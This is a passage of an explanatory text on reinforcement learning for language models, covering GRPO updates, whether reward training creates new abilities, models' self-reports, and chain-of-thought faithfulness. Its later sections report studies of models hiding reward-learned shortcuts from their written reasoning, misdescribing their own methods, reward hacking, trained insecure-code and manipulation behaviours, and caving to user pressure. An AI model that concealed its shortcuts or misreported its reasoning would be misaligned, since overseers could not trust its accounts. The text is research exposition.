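Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model produces text, so researchers can train it with reward and then ask it what it has learned.

A language model learns from both text and reward. It first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, which teaches it facts, methods and explanations. It can also write out its reasoning before answering. Developers then train it with a policy gradient method. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. The reward often comes from an automatic check of whether the final answer is correct.

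Suppose the courier has read every traffic report ever written about the river and talks himself through his choice at the gate each morning. Afterwards he hears only "on time" or "late". His reasoning can draw on everything he has read, but the update that makes him more likely to reason and turn the same way tomorrow uses only that verdict. So the training is model-free, even though the agent it changes may have a very good world model.

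### One GRPO update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers as its baseline, so it doesn't need a critic, which for a language model is usually a second network of about the same size.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths question and two are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

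- mean: 2/8 = 0.25
- standard deviation: √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433
- each correct answer: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

Every token in an answer gets that answer's number. The update makes tokens in correct answers more likely and tokens in wrong answers less likely. The original version also divides by the answer's length, limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and penalises the model for moving far from a reference version of itself.

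If a correct answer spends three lines on a mistaken approach before dropping it, those lines get +1.73 too. A wrong answer with nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth gets −0.58 on all ten. Repetition corrects some of this, as it does for the courier. For example, if all eight answers are equally long and open with the same word, the pushes on that word cancel out (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 ≈ 0). *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step separately, which worked better but requires a judge that can tell good steps from bad ones.

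Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of two basic limits of such training, with the lack of credit for single steps as the other. Sampling more answers per question makes it less likely that all of them are wrong. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight answers, and a 47% chance in the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used.

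### Choosing among methods the model already has

A model can learn from a question only if it sometimes answers it correctly, so reward training might just make successful strategies more common without adding new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reward-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

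Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level maths questions. For 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain its success.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts, and training raises one rate to 60% and lowers the other to 0. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each one, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first and never solves the second.

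In real models, it is hard to know which strategies were there before reward training. To control this, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, invented a kind of arithmetic with scrambled symbols and taught it to a small model from worked examples. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The worked examples used the two methods at random, regardless of the type of problem.

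After this teaching, the model also picked its method at random and got about 80% of short problems right. GRPO training on longer problems then raised its accuracy on those to at least 95%, mainly because it learned to work forwards on one kind of problem and backwards on the other. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. No new method appeared in any run. Training also made the models carry out their existing methods more reliably.

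None of the examples had indicated which method suits which problem, so the model did learn something new. It learned to "work backwards when the starting number is missing" from right-or-wrong marks alone, and this is a heuristic in the same sense as the courier's rule about the bridge.

### How small the change can be

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens that account for a trained model's better answers. They tested a 4-billion-parameter base model and a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 competition maths problems. On a single attempt, the base model got 10.0% right and the trained model got 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This combination got 18.4% right, achieving 90.5%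 of the improvement from training.

Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%. The trained model also writes "Wait" almost six times per answer, often before checking its work, while the base model hardly ever does. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule, its score fell to 4.5%. The trained model has apparently learned when to stop and check, and copying the word without the timing interrupts reasoning that was going well. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly concludes that reward-trained models learn heuristics for using mechanisms the base model already has.

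At 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. The combination solved 67.5%, so some of the trained model's choices are useful in ways that don't show when it is used alone, because its answers are less varied.

The change to the network can also be tiny. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in total, which adjust the strength of fixed changes to the network's weights. With GRPO, the model reached 91% on a set of school-level maths problems. When they trained the 13 numbers to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83%.

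The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table, so it is unclear how much of the 91% came from the training. The harder tests are more informative. Across six sets of maths problems, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when the researchers trained only 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when they trained the whole network. Training only 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole network.

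Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reward by saying that it gives the model less to absorb. A right-or-wrong mark contains at most one bit, whereas a model that imitates a solution has to fit every word of it, including those that don't matter. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. That is plausible, since the 26 bytes that were trained could hardly contain much mathematics. But the result covers only maths, and models from another family needed about ten times as many trained numbers to do equally well.

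### Building new abilities from old steps

Even if reward training only makes familiar steps more reliable, it can produce solutions that the base model would almost never find. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so all 256 attempts in a test would almost certainly fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reward training creates new abilities by improving performance on the simpler tasks they combine.

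Experiments on combining skills have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills and found that they usually failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Their trained models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and arrange the calculation in ways they had not seen.

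The choice of training problems seems to matter a great deal. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems joined in pairs, then tested them on problems joined in threes. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69% right, compared with 40% after training on single problems. Training on easier problems can also help models learn harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training gets stuck because models get every answer wrong on the problems that most need new reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* repeated the test with many attempts and found that reward training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

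There is good evidence that much of the improvement in these experiments came from models choosing better among methods they already had and carrying them out more reliably. The stronger claim, that reward training can never take a model beyond what it could already do, looks wrong. Most of the detailed experiments used fairly small models, and the balance between using existing methods better and gaining new abilities could be different in the largest ones.

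Reward can also teach a model to choose a method for a bad reason. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on tasks where a superficial feature of the prompt usually accompanied the need for a tool. The agents learned to use the tool when they saw the feature, whether or not the task required it. The CoinRun agents similarly ran to the end of the level because the coin had always been there. The effect largely disappeared when the feature and the need for the tool coincided less than about 80% of the time, and an extra reward for using the tool only when necessary removed it.

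### Describing a trained tendency

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report tendencies they have acquired by training them on examples of a behaviour without describing it. In one experiment, the examples were choices between gambles in which the model always took the risk. Asked how it was disposed to choose between two lotteries, the trained model answered "risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on computer code with security flaws, could state that its code was insecure.

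Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with freely available models. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted how many answers correctly described the trained behaviour:

| Trained behaviour | Correct self-descriptions |
|---|---|
| Taking risky gambles | 100% |
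| Writing insecure code | 82–85% |
| Getting a user to say a secret word | 56–72% |

The ranges cover two ways of training the model and, for the last behaviour, two secret words.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that they could produce nearly the same self-descriptions by adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The pattern may simply push the model towards anything to do with risk, which could make it more likely both to pick the risky gamble and to answer "risk" when asked about itself. The model would then describe itself correctly without having examined its own behaviour.

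This explanation works less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its own choices, and a general push towards one word could not produce such a list of numbers.

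Newer work suggests that a model's self-descriptions follow what it has learned. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it broadly harmful, then on data that reversed the change. The model rated itself as more harmful after the first round than before the training or after the second round. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model learned to answer in French whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. It almost never reported this behaviour until it had learned it, and then did so more than half the time, with no sign of a long period in which it reliably behaved this way but could not report it. Its reports were still far from perfect.

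These studies are only indirect evidence about agents like the courier. The models in Betley and colleagues' experiments and in Bozoukov and colleagues' replications learned from examples of the behaviour, whereas the courier learned from the results of his own actions. Copying many risky choices may teach a model a general idea of being risk-seeking that it would not learn from being rewarded for correct answers.

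### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Models are much worse at reporting behaviour that nobody has just trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what the models did in nine sets of tests, on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates of a behaviour across conditions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

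When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. One model wrongly predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. A model's behaviour also matched other models' predictions about themselves better than its own predictions. The models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

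Blandfort and Pawar included three of the most advanced model families, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They found no clear improvement, though their data could not rule out a small one. They conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves.

This is consistent with Betley and colleagues' results, because the questions are very different. A model that always takes the risk can describe its tendency in one word, but to predict how often it will give in on questions about law compared with chemistry, a model would need an estimate for each subject. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such rates exist only in the policy and that the model doesn't represent them anywhere while it answers a question.

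Models can learn to predict themselves to some extent. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. When Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar, the models learned to predict only the behaviours they had been trained on. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

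### What the written reasoning leaves out

A model that reasons in words might reveal its heuristics without being asked. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. The rate of mention was often below 20%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which summarises the study, adds that rewarding correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but that the improvement soon levelled off. When the training rewarded a shortcut, the models learned to use it without saying so, although nothing in the training discouraged them from mentioning it.

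This is the closest of these studies to the courier's situation, because the models learned the shortcuts from reward. GRPO's arithmetic suggests why the reasoning need not mention them. If two answers are correct, their tokens get the same +1.73 whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only the answer does not ensure that the written reasoning contributes to it, or that a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

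Later results are more varied. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than other models, but not always faithful. They often reveal shortcuts that take several steps to work out and often omit ones they can use directly. One possible explanation is that a model needs to write down the steps of a complicated shortcut to use it. Disclosure also varied with the type of hint in an experiment on 445 logic puzzles cited by *Lie to Me* (2026), where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that reward training can make models use shortcuts more often without a matching increase in how often they disclose them.

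Leaving something out is weaker evidence of ignorance than getting it wrong. The hint is in the prompt, so a model might well identify it if asked directly, as card players reported more when psychologists asked detailed questions. The studies of written reasoning therefore show that people can't rely on models to volunteer their heuristics, but not whether models could report them if asked.

Like Susie with her cigarette pack, one model credited its success to a method it had not used. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the model, when asked how it had done an addition, described the schoolbook method, although researchers who examined its internal activity found that it had computed the sum another way. Reward training did not cause this. The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts that describe the schoolbook method, and had separately learned a way to get the right answer.
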